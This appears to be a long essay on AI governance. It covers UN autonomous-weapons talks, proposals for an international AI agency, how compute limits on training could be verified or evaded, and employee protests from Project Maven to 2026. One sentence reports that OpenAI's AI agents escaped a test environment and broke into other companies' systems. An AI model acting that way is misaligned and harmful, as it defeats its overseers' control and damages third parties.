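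The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners feared. In 2019, on a proposal from Russia, the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention. In Geneva, states dropped both the protocol and the words "prohibitions and restrictions", so delegates can now spend two years arguing about whether the text should be legally binding. Countries such as Ireland and Brazil accepted this because they feared ending up with nothing. They could still leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines, and Løvold thinks they will have to.

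### Who asked for an international AI agency

In the pause letter, FLI asked for "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI" but didn't say whether they should be national or international. In its April policy brief, it asked for national agencies. This was a natural request if the leading laboratories were mostly American, but it left open who would check a pause that included laboratories in other countries.

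That same month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, and Anka Reuel, an AI governance researcher at Stanford, called in *The Economist* for an International Agency for AI, a neutral non-profit with support from governments, companies and academics. In May Marcus told a US Senate committee that the world might eventually need something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but for AI safety. An organisation like CERN does research and has no power to inspect a company or stop a training run.

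OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a stricter proposal in *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release a model. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

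OpenAI's proposal for an international agency comes close to general restraint, and it came from the company the pause letter had been aimed at. But OpenAI wanted the agency for future systems and thought current ones needed no such control. Altman could therefore support inspections in principle while continuing to train models. The proposal also suited OpenAI's view of its own importance, since the comparison to nuclear weapons implied that its products mattered a great deal.

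In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he added two other models, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the same speech he asked states to conclude a treaty against autonomous weapons by 2026, though he did not make either proposal depend on the other.

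The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness. The IAEA's inspectors have their strongest powers in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency built the same way would have its weakest powers in the countries with the leading AI laboratories.

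States have so far created the weakest of the bodies Guterres mentioned. His advisory body on AI considered an international agency and, in September 2024, decided not to recommend one yet. A year later the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop. At the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

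### From the weapons talks to the UN's work on AI

Gill is the clearest link between the two sets of negotiations. He chaired the expert group on weapons in 2017 and 2018, then ran the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation, and in 2022 Guterres appointed him envoy on technology. As envoy, he sat on the advisory body that decided against recommending an agency, and his office supported the body's work.

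Gill had been a chair in Geneva, not a campaigner, and India, which he represented, voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. In Geneva he had got hostile governments to agree on principles. The UN's approach to AI in general looks rather similar, starting with a shared account of the science and a place to talk and leaving any limits for later. UN bodies often start that way, so Gill shouldn't be credited with the approach. But he had watched states struggle over a definition of autonomous weapons, which gave him good reason not to open with a demand for a ban.

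Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, made a similar move from the other side of the debate. She was one of the hosts at Belén in 2023, and two years later she and her Spanish colleague led the talks in New York that produced the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The talks were held in the General Assembly, where a single objection cannot block a text, and finished within months.

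Neither of them seems to have had anything to do with the pause letter. Some people moved from the weapons talks to the UN's work on AI, which also grew out of the same debates but had much milder aims than FLI's. States also kept autonomous weapons separate from that work. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, so diplomats still have to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

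### Checking a limit on training

A treaty on either subject would need a way to verify that countries were complying, and for autonomous weapons there is hardly one. Whether a weapon can fire without human approval depends on its software, which an army can copy onto thousands of drones overnight. The army could show inspectors a version that waits for a human to approve each target, then replace it after they leave. Inspectors would also have to find the small groups that the signatories of the 2015 letter expected to acquire such weapons.

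Training a very large model is harder to hide, at least for now, because it needs so much hardware. Take the 10^26 operations at which Biden's executive order required companies to report. An H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

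With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. An inspectorate could use this in several steps:

1. It would count chips as they leave the factory. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.
2. It would locate the large data centres from chip sales, electricity supply and satellite pictures, and compare them with what each country has declared.
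3. It would check what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, published in the same month as the pause letter. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of the record and see whether they got the same snapshots.
4. It would add up the declared work. If that accounts for nearly all the time the chips could have been running, there is little room left for a secret training run.

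FLI's April brief had already proposed measuring compute, but Shavit was more specific about how rivals could check on each other. The equipment for the third step did not exist when FLI asked for a "verifiable" pause, so laboratories could not have used it in a six-month halt beginning that spring.

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The institute, a Californian non-profit, thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under its draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors smaller ones. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

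These limits are very low, mainly because of better algorithms. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the draft's ceiling of 10^24 is around a twentieth of the level at which FLI wanted laboratories to stop in 2023. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about half a million dollars in 2025. A group that hid exactly that many and ran them day and night would need about five years to reach the ceiling, so the institute has left a margin. But inspectors looking for two servers can't rely on satellite pictures and power lines, and the search becomes more like the one for weapons software as the limit falls.

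Chips sold before the counting began are another difficulty. Nobody has a full list of their locations, and smugglers have moved some across borders despite American export controls. A country that wanted to cheat could leave part of its stock undeclared from the start, and the sums in the fourth step would still appear to balance.

Inspectors would also have trouble telling training from ordinary use, because the same chips do both. Since 2024, developers have improved their models a great deal through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computation in that process goes into running the model, as it does when a customer asks a question. A data centre could therefore appear to be serving the public while it was producing a better system. The draft sets a separate, lower limit for this later stage of training, but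 inspectors would still have to detect it.

The institute would also restrict research into better algorithms. That would help if it worked, but research needs few people and little equipment, so inspectors would have little to count. The draft relies here on legal prohibitions, intelligence services and whistleblowers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to rely on much the same things, so restricting research lacks the advantage that limiting hardware has over such a treaty.

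How strict verification must be depends on how much harm one breach could do. If a state secretly builds a few hundred autonomous drones, people may die, but a weapons treaty could survive and still be useful. The institute fears that a single secret project could produce a system nobody can control. A limit on training is easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, but people who share that fear need it verified far more strictly.

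Much rougher checks might have been enough for a six-month pause. Only a handful of companies could train something larger than GPT-4 in 2023, and employees or electricity bills would probably have revealed any cheating. Political will was missing in Geneva, and the institute concedes that governments do not yet have it for its agreement either.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

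By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were calling for a slowdown. Guterres said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He concluded that governments had to coordinate.

On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, UN chief António Guterres spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He called on states to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, adds that he thought countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral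 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to tell each other about serious incidents and near misses. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

This is much less than the agency he had favoured in 2023. Independent oversight could grow into inspections, but he did not propose a limit on training, and a country could adopt everything on his list without any laboratory slowing down. That may make the list easier to agree on.

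The next day he told the Security Council that states should urgently start negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had wanted that treaty finished by the end of 2026. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica (2026), so responsibility for the new deadline will pass to a successor whom states had not yet chosen when he set it.

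## Project Maven and employee refusal

In 2018, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over definitions, AI researchers and engineers won two concessions by refusing to do certain work. Google staff got the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and a group of professors got a promise from the South Korean university KAIST within days. FLI could not easily use this tactic in 2023, because most signatories of the pause letter did not work at large AI laboratories. Employees of those laboratories have since written several letters, but they have seldom withheld work.

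### What Google was building

The Pentagon had more drone footage than its analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out objects in the video. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported that the software could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review. Stop Killer Robots' *Rise of the tech workers* recalls that campaigners against autonomous weapons feared the software would soon go from identifying objects to identifying targets.

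Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Dublin, heard about Maven in late 2017 from a colleague in San Francisco. She told the Internet Health Report (2022) that her team would have to help build data centres with no outside connection so that Google could process classified information. When she asked why the company wanted something so complex and expensive, she was told it was for Maven. She remembers plans for a screen that would let a user click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' contacts. Colleagues she told found it hard to believe.

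Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher at Google, had started organising against the contract that year. The wider public learned of it in early 2018 from Kate Conger, a reporter at Gizmodo.

Maven was a fairly small contract. Laura Nolan thought the executives' real goal was to win JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth about $10 billion. If so, the protest threatened much more revenue than Maven brought in, which gave executives a reason to resist it.

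### The letter, the resignations and the principles

In an open letter, Whittaker asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 employees had signed the letter by early April 2018, and *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) gives a later figure of about 4,000. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees, so about one in twenty signed.

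The employees answered the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway. Common Dreams (2018) quotes them saying that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", because Google had a special reputation and billions of users. That answer was enough for people who mainly wanted to keep their own company out of the business of war. It would not have worked for the pause letter, because a rival that trained the next model would have defeated the letter's purpose.

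By mid-May more than a dozen Google employees had resigned, according to a Gizmodo report cited at the time by Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons. More than 800 academics signed a statement supporting the staff. In early June Google's executives said they would not renew the contract, and a few days later they published AI principles.

In its AI principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". In October 2018 it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, reportedly because the work might conflict with those principles.

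The staff got only part of what they wanted. Google let the Maven contract run out instead of cancelling it, and the principles still allowed other military work. Laura Nolan found them so weak that she resigned. She argued that no treaty defines what surveillance is acceptable, so a promise to respect international norms would rule out very little.

Laura Nolan then joined Stop Killer Robots and spoke to diplomats at a campaign briefing in Geneva that November. Another Google engineer, Amr Gaber, had done the same in August. The campaign that Maven protesters went on to join was therefore the one against autonomous weapons. Nolan called these weapons a "canary in the coal mine" for automated decisions about jobs and welfare. FLI's Jones had made a similar argument about a race to AGI.

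### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre on AI and defence with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join the global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, who had announced the 2015 weapons letter with Stuart Russell, asked the university for assurances and did not get them.

He then organised a boycott with 56 signatories from 30 countries, including Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). They would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

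The letter came out on 4 April, the same day as news of the Maven letter and a few days before a CCW meeting. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, quickly said that the university had no intention of developing such weapons and promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". Walsh called off the boycott on 9 April.

KAIST gave up very little. It kept the centre and its partnership with Hanwha, and if Shin was telling the truth, it never had any plans to abandon. The professors also had no way to inspect the laboratory. But they had asked for this assurance before and been ignored, so the boycott probably did at least get them an answer. Unlike the pause letter, the boycott also imposed a penalty that KAIST could end by meeting a specific, easy condition.

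### Why refusal worked

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, offers two explanations for these successes. Haydn Belfield worked at CSER in Cambridge.

One explanation treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what governments or companies should do about it. Such groups tend to have most influence when an issue is new and confusing. It also helps if they can reach decision-makers, have respected data, get involved before positions harden, and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers met these conditions fairly well, though nobody had data on the harm from weapons that armies had not yet used.

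The other explanation is workers' bargaining power, which depends on how much a refusal would hurt the employer and how well the employee can bear the consequences. Companies could not find enough AI specialists, so even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and those who quit could expect another job. Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

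Bargaining power explains Maven better, since thousands of people Google needed every day signed the letter. The signatories of the KAIST letter did not work for the university and could withhold only their collaboration and good opinion. Those matter to a research university but would matter much less to an arms company.

In an appendix, Belfield adds that employees might act as "veto players", people who must agree to any change. On this view, the United States could not bring the leading AI companies into weapons work unless the government, the managers and the staff all consented. This seems too strong. Google's staff could keep Google out of a project, but the Pentagon could and did hire another company. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that the data company Palantir had taken over Maven work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew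 out of Maven.

The protest against Project Maven did more to change who did the work than to stop it. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to stop a technology, but many of the signatories might not have minded, because they asked in their letter only that Google stay out.

### How the forecast turned out

Belfield expected most of the researchers' advantages to last. He was unsure whether the supply of AI specialists would catch up with demand, and whether a larger, more varied workforce would stay united.

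| Source of bargaining power | Belfield's view in 2020 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Companies that sell to the public have to care about public opinion | Still true of Google, but military customers matter more |
| The structure of bargaining | Unfavourable, with few unions and many non-disclosure agreements | Still unfavourable, though DeepMind staff in London have sought a union |
| Skills | Hard to replace | Very hard to replace for a few people, less so for most |
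| The job market | Demand exceeded supply, but supply would grow | Layoffs have weakened many employees |
| Willingness to act together | Fairly high | Hundreds sign letters, but few resign |

Google became much less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people almost immediately and more within days, about 50 in all according to the group behind the protests.

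On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Six years earlier he had said that the best thing AI researchers could do was to "vote with their feet", which Belfield quotes at the start of his paper. Hassabis has since told staff that nothing about the principles had changed and that Google still weighs benefits against harms. The 2018 promises, however, had ruled out some uses in advance, which weighing each contract as it comes does not do.

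The next big test came in April 2026, when Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported on 27 April that more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had written to Pichai. Within about a day, news broke that Google had signed. Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that the deal covers "any lawful purpose".

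The workforce of Google's parent company had more than doubled since 2018, and the 600 signers were well under half a percent of it. Staff told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had reduced their leverage. Fear of dismissal after 2024 may also have kept people from signing, though that is hard to measure.

The most detailed account of the dispute is by Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned after the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he writes that he never expected mass action to work. He thought Google could do without 100 ordinary engineers but not without a few stars, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to fight for limits on military use. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and took risks that most employees would avoid, such as sending the terms directly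 to Hassabis.

Turner reached the people in charge. Dean had lunch with him, and Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. The access that Belfield considered important remained, but it no longer led to much. Dean had signed FLI's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner thought this obliged Dean to leave. Dean left in August 2026 but does not seem to have said publicly that the deal was the reason.

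Turner was even more disappointed in the expert community. In February 2026 he asked Russell and Bengio to speak up for limits on military AI. Bengio's office declined. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee he chairs, and the audience at its conference supported one almost unanimously. Russell himself told the conference that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket", but the association then dropped a promised poll of its members and published nothing. Experts who agree with each other may still fail to act together when a powerful government is on the other side.

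Belfield most clearly underestimated the government. In 2018 the Pentagon accepted Google's departure from Maven. By 2026 it was threatening to punish a company that refused its terms, which made giving in to staff much riskier for managers than it had been in 2018.

Even so, the Maven protest still had effects years later. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven eight years earlier. He also notes that Google apparently withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. That spring, DeepMind staff in London were still trying to recover the 2018 promises. They asked Google to recognise two unions, restore the pledge on weapons and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such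 as Gemini.

### Whether the pause letter used this lever

FLI addressed the pause letter to AI laboratories, as the Maven signatories had addressed theirs to Google. But FLI was an outside organization, and very few laboratory employees signed its letter. FLI did not ask laboratory staff to refuse to work on models larger than GPT-4, and nobody seems to have gone on strike for a pause.

A strike at an AI company would have been harder to organise than the Maven protest. A Google engineer could oppose Maven and keep working on search and email, while an OpenAI researcher who refused to train larger models would have been refusing the main part of the job. Employees at AI companies also often hold shares whose value depends on the next model. A walkout at one laboratory might only have helped its competitors.

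FLI could have tried something closer to the KAIST boycott. At least four people who signed that boycott (Russell, Bengio, Bart Selman and Ramón López de Mántaras) also signed the pause letter. Professors like them could have refused to collaborate with OpenAI or host its researchers until it agreed to pause if its rivals did. This might have failed because by 2023 the leading laboratories needed universities less than KAIST did. But it would have put some pressure on the laboratories, whereas the pause letter's signatories applied almost none apart from publicity.

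Whittaker, the best-known Maven organiser, did not see the new warnings about AI as a continuation of her campaign. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to warn that AI might come to threaten humanity. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker said that such fears distracted people from the handful of corporations that control the technology. She complained that Hinton had not supported employees who took risks to oppose harm at Google. He said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving, and she replied that it was not more effective, because the real power lay in "being able to withhold your labor collectively".

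Whittaker's criticism of Hinton is a little incomplete, since he joined the KAIST boycott in the same month as the Maven letter. But he risked less by boycotting a foreign university than he would have by confronting his own employer, which was her point. She had left Google in 2019 and says the company forced her out, which Google denies.

The following month Whittaker criticised the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. She told Context that it overshadowed existing harms, and that meaningful regulation would come from pressure by the people most at risk. She pointed to screenwriters and actors who were trying to limit the use of AI in their workplaces. Hollywood's writers were on strike at the time, and that autumn they won contract terms that placed narrow limits on studios' use of AI.

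### Employee letters since 2023

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

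They did not ask any company to stop or slow its work. But Belfield had listed non-disclosure agreements among the main weaknesses in employees' position, and this was an attempt to remove a similar restriction. Employees who cannot describe a danger in public will have trouble getting outside support for a refusal.

The dispute of February 2026 was closer to Maven. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits from its contract by 27 February, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on mass domestic surveillance. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking the leaders of both firms to "stand together" and refuse the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Nearly 900 people eventually signed, according to Fortune (2026).

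This letter was meant to address the problem of rivals. If one company refused, the Pentagon could turn to another, as it had after Maven, but if all of them refused, it could not get the best models. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own deal. It said the contract protected both limits, but some analysts found large loopholes in the wording.

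Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products. Employees of rival companies, including Dean, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. A judge later called the Pentagon's action illegal retaliation. In this case, the company's management decided to refuse and held to it. Staff elsewhere supported the decision, but few risked their own jobs. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute, and Turner knew of only one other person who had resigned over Google's deal.

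### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development itself. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that progress.

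*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the first day's list, which has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Several company leaders signed, as did Victoria Krakovna, a founder of FLI who had also signed in 2023. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

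A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that Altman said developers might "have to pace" their work. A security breach, rather than a petition or a strike, had halted training at a leading laboratory.

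The signatories did not ask for a halt, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they did not agree among themselves. Their letter was a step towards general restraint, but a much more cautious one than the pause letter.

It was also a different kind of act from the Maven protest:

| Date | Who acted | Whom they addressed | What they withheld | What followed |
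|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | Their chief executive | Over a dozen resigned | Google left Maven |
| April 2018 | 56 AI researchers | KAIST | All collaboration | KAIST gave an assurance within days |
| March 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | AI laboratories and governments | Nothing | No pause |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former AI company employees | AI companies | Nothing | No general agreement |
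| February 2026 | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees | Their leaders | Very little | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| April 2026 | Over 600 Google employees | Their chief executive | At least two resigned afterwards | Google had already signed |
| July 2026 | Over 1,100 AI company employees | The US government | Nothing | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

Employees can refuse work without anybody's permission, and doing so hurts their employer. Petitioning the government doesn't hurt the employer, and the employees have to wait for officials to act. Companies don't normally endorse a strike against themselves, so the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic are a fair sign that this letter posed little threat to them.

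Petitioning may still have been the sensible choice. Staff at one laboratory can't slow down the others, but a government can set rules for all the companies in its territory and negotiate with other governments about the rest. Employees who rely on refusal also have to organize again for every new project, which a law would make unnecessary. In 2018, after Maven, two Google employees protesting a censored search engine for China complained that relying on staff to catch each bad decision was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

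The two methods could work together. Employees at the leading laboratories could each promise to stop certain work once enough people at rival companies had made the same promise, so that nobody would have to fall behind alone. Turner observes that such a group would be difficult to keep together, because a company could offer the group's most valuable members enough money to stay. He imagines a retention bonus of $15 million, which is small compared with what a delay might cost.

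Employees may not have long to use their power. Belfield argued that they were powerful because companies could not find replacements for them, but the automation that the July signatories warned about would provide those replacements. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code it merged.

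## The 2020 halts on selling facial recognition to police

Over four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each ruled out selling facial recognition to American police, at least for a time. Amazon's staff had asked for this, much as Google's had objected to Maven, but the companies also faced two years of published evidence that the software made more errors on some groups' faces than on others. Timnit Gebru, who helped produce that evidence, later became one of the sharpest critics of FLI's pause letter, although the letter's opening sentence cited one of her papers.

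### How the audits worked

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. That task is simpler than the face matching police use, which compares a face with a database to identify the person.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard set of test photographs and 86% of another. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the first set, so a program could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95%. The two researchers therefore made their own test:

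1. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries elect many women, and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour.
2. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. Buolamwini and Gebru called the first three types lighter and the other three darker.
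3. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.
4. They worked out the error rate for each combination of sex and skin type.

| Error rate in 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
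| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column would not have known that IBM's service misclassified a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained some of this, since the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were about as sharp as the European ones and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern was much the same, and all of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. They were more cautious about the cause, suggesting that skin colour might go together with face shapes, or with ways of looking male or female, that were rare in the companies' training pictures.

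Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto then joined Buolamwini to repeat the test in August 2018 and see whether the companies had responded. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) found that all three had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had cut the gap between its best and worst groups from 20.8 points to 1.5, while IBM had only halved its gap.

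Buolamwini and Raji also tested Amazon's Rekognition for the first time. It misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. They thought naming several competitors at once had put pressure on each to improve, which is plausible. But nobody had tested Amazon in 2017, so its poor result can't show that companies improve more slowly when auditors leave them out.

The repairs were awkward for anyone who wanted the police to stop using face matching altogether, because a company can answer a complaint about mistakes by making fewer of them. Stuart Russell saw the same weakness in the argument that autonomous weapons would hit the wrong people. The auditors knew this, and Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), who included Buolamwini and the Google researcher Margaret Mitchell, warned that audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect. IBM, for example, had tried to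 make its software fairer by collecting a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs, without asking the people in them.

### The campaign against Rekognition

In May 2018, the ACLU called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. That summer it used the software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with a collection of police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. VentureBeat reported that members of colour were twice as likely as white members to get a false match. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting, and that police should set it much higher.

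Campaigners also appealed to city councils. San Francisco banned its police and other agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed that summer. San Francisco's ban applied whichever company supplied the technology, but only in that city. A halt by Amazon would affect police across the country, though they could still buy from other suppliers.

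Shareholder votes were a third way to press Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments. Amazon tried to block a vote on a proposal to end those sales, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission made it hold one, as GeekWire reported in April 2019. The proposal failed by a huge margin. Shareholders voted on Rekognition again on 27 May 2020, two weeks before the halt, according to Access Now, and those proposals also failed.

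Amazon meanwhile criticized the second audit. AWS, its cloud computing division, complained in a post that Buolamwini and Raji had not used the recommended features or published their confidence levels, and that Amazon could not reproduce the results. In April 2019 a group of AI researchers replied with an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported 26 signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Gebru and employees of Google, Facebook and Microsoft also signed. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* later reported around 45 signatories.

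Most of the letter is a technical argument:

- Amazon said that guessing someone's sex has nothing to do with matching faces. The researchers answered that the two are closely related, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other.
- Amazon said that the auditors had used the product wrongly. The researchers pointed out that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of two police forces known to use Rekognition, had admitted ignoring Amazon's advice on confidence settings.
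- Amazon said it could not check the work. The researchers replied that the photographs were available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft had got comparable results by following the published method.
- Amazon said it had found no differences between ethnic groups. The researchers considered this beside the point, because people of one ethnicity can have very different skin.

The second answer is the strongest because it concerns what police did. The first shows only that there was reason to worry. Better evidence came at the end of 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching programs. In comparisons of two photographs, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. AWS had mentioned NIST's tests as an existing standard, but Amazon did not submit Rekognition to this one.

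The researchers wanted sales halted because "legislation and safeguards to prevent misuse are not in place". They also feared "automation bias", the habit of trusting a computer's answer more than it deserves.

### Three companies in four days

Amazon kept selling facial recognition to police for another 14 months. On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police racism spread across the country.

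IBM moved first, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress who were working on police reform. IBM (2020) stated that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and opposed using any company's software for mass surveillance or racial profiling. These statements took up one paragraph of a letter mostly about police misconduct and job training. Krishna also wanted sellers and users of AI to test it for bias and have the results audited, which is close to what Buolamwini and Gebru had been asking for.

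Amazon announced its one-year halt on 10 June and gave no reason for the timing. Pisani and O'Brien (2020) reported in *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year* that it was unclear whether the halt covered federal agencies, and that Amazon did not answer questions about it.

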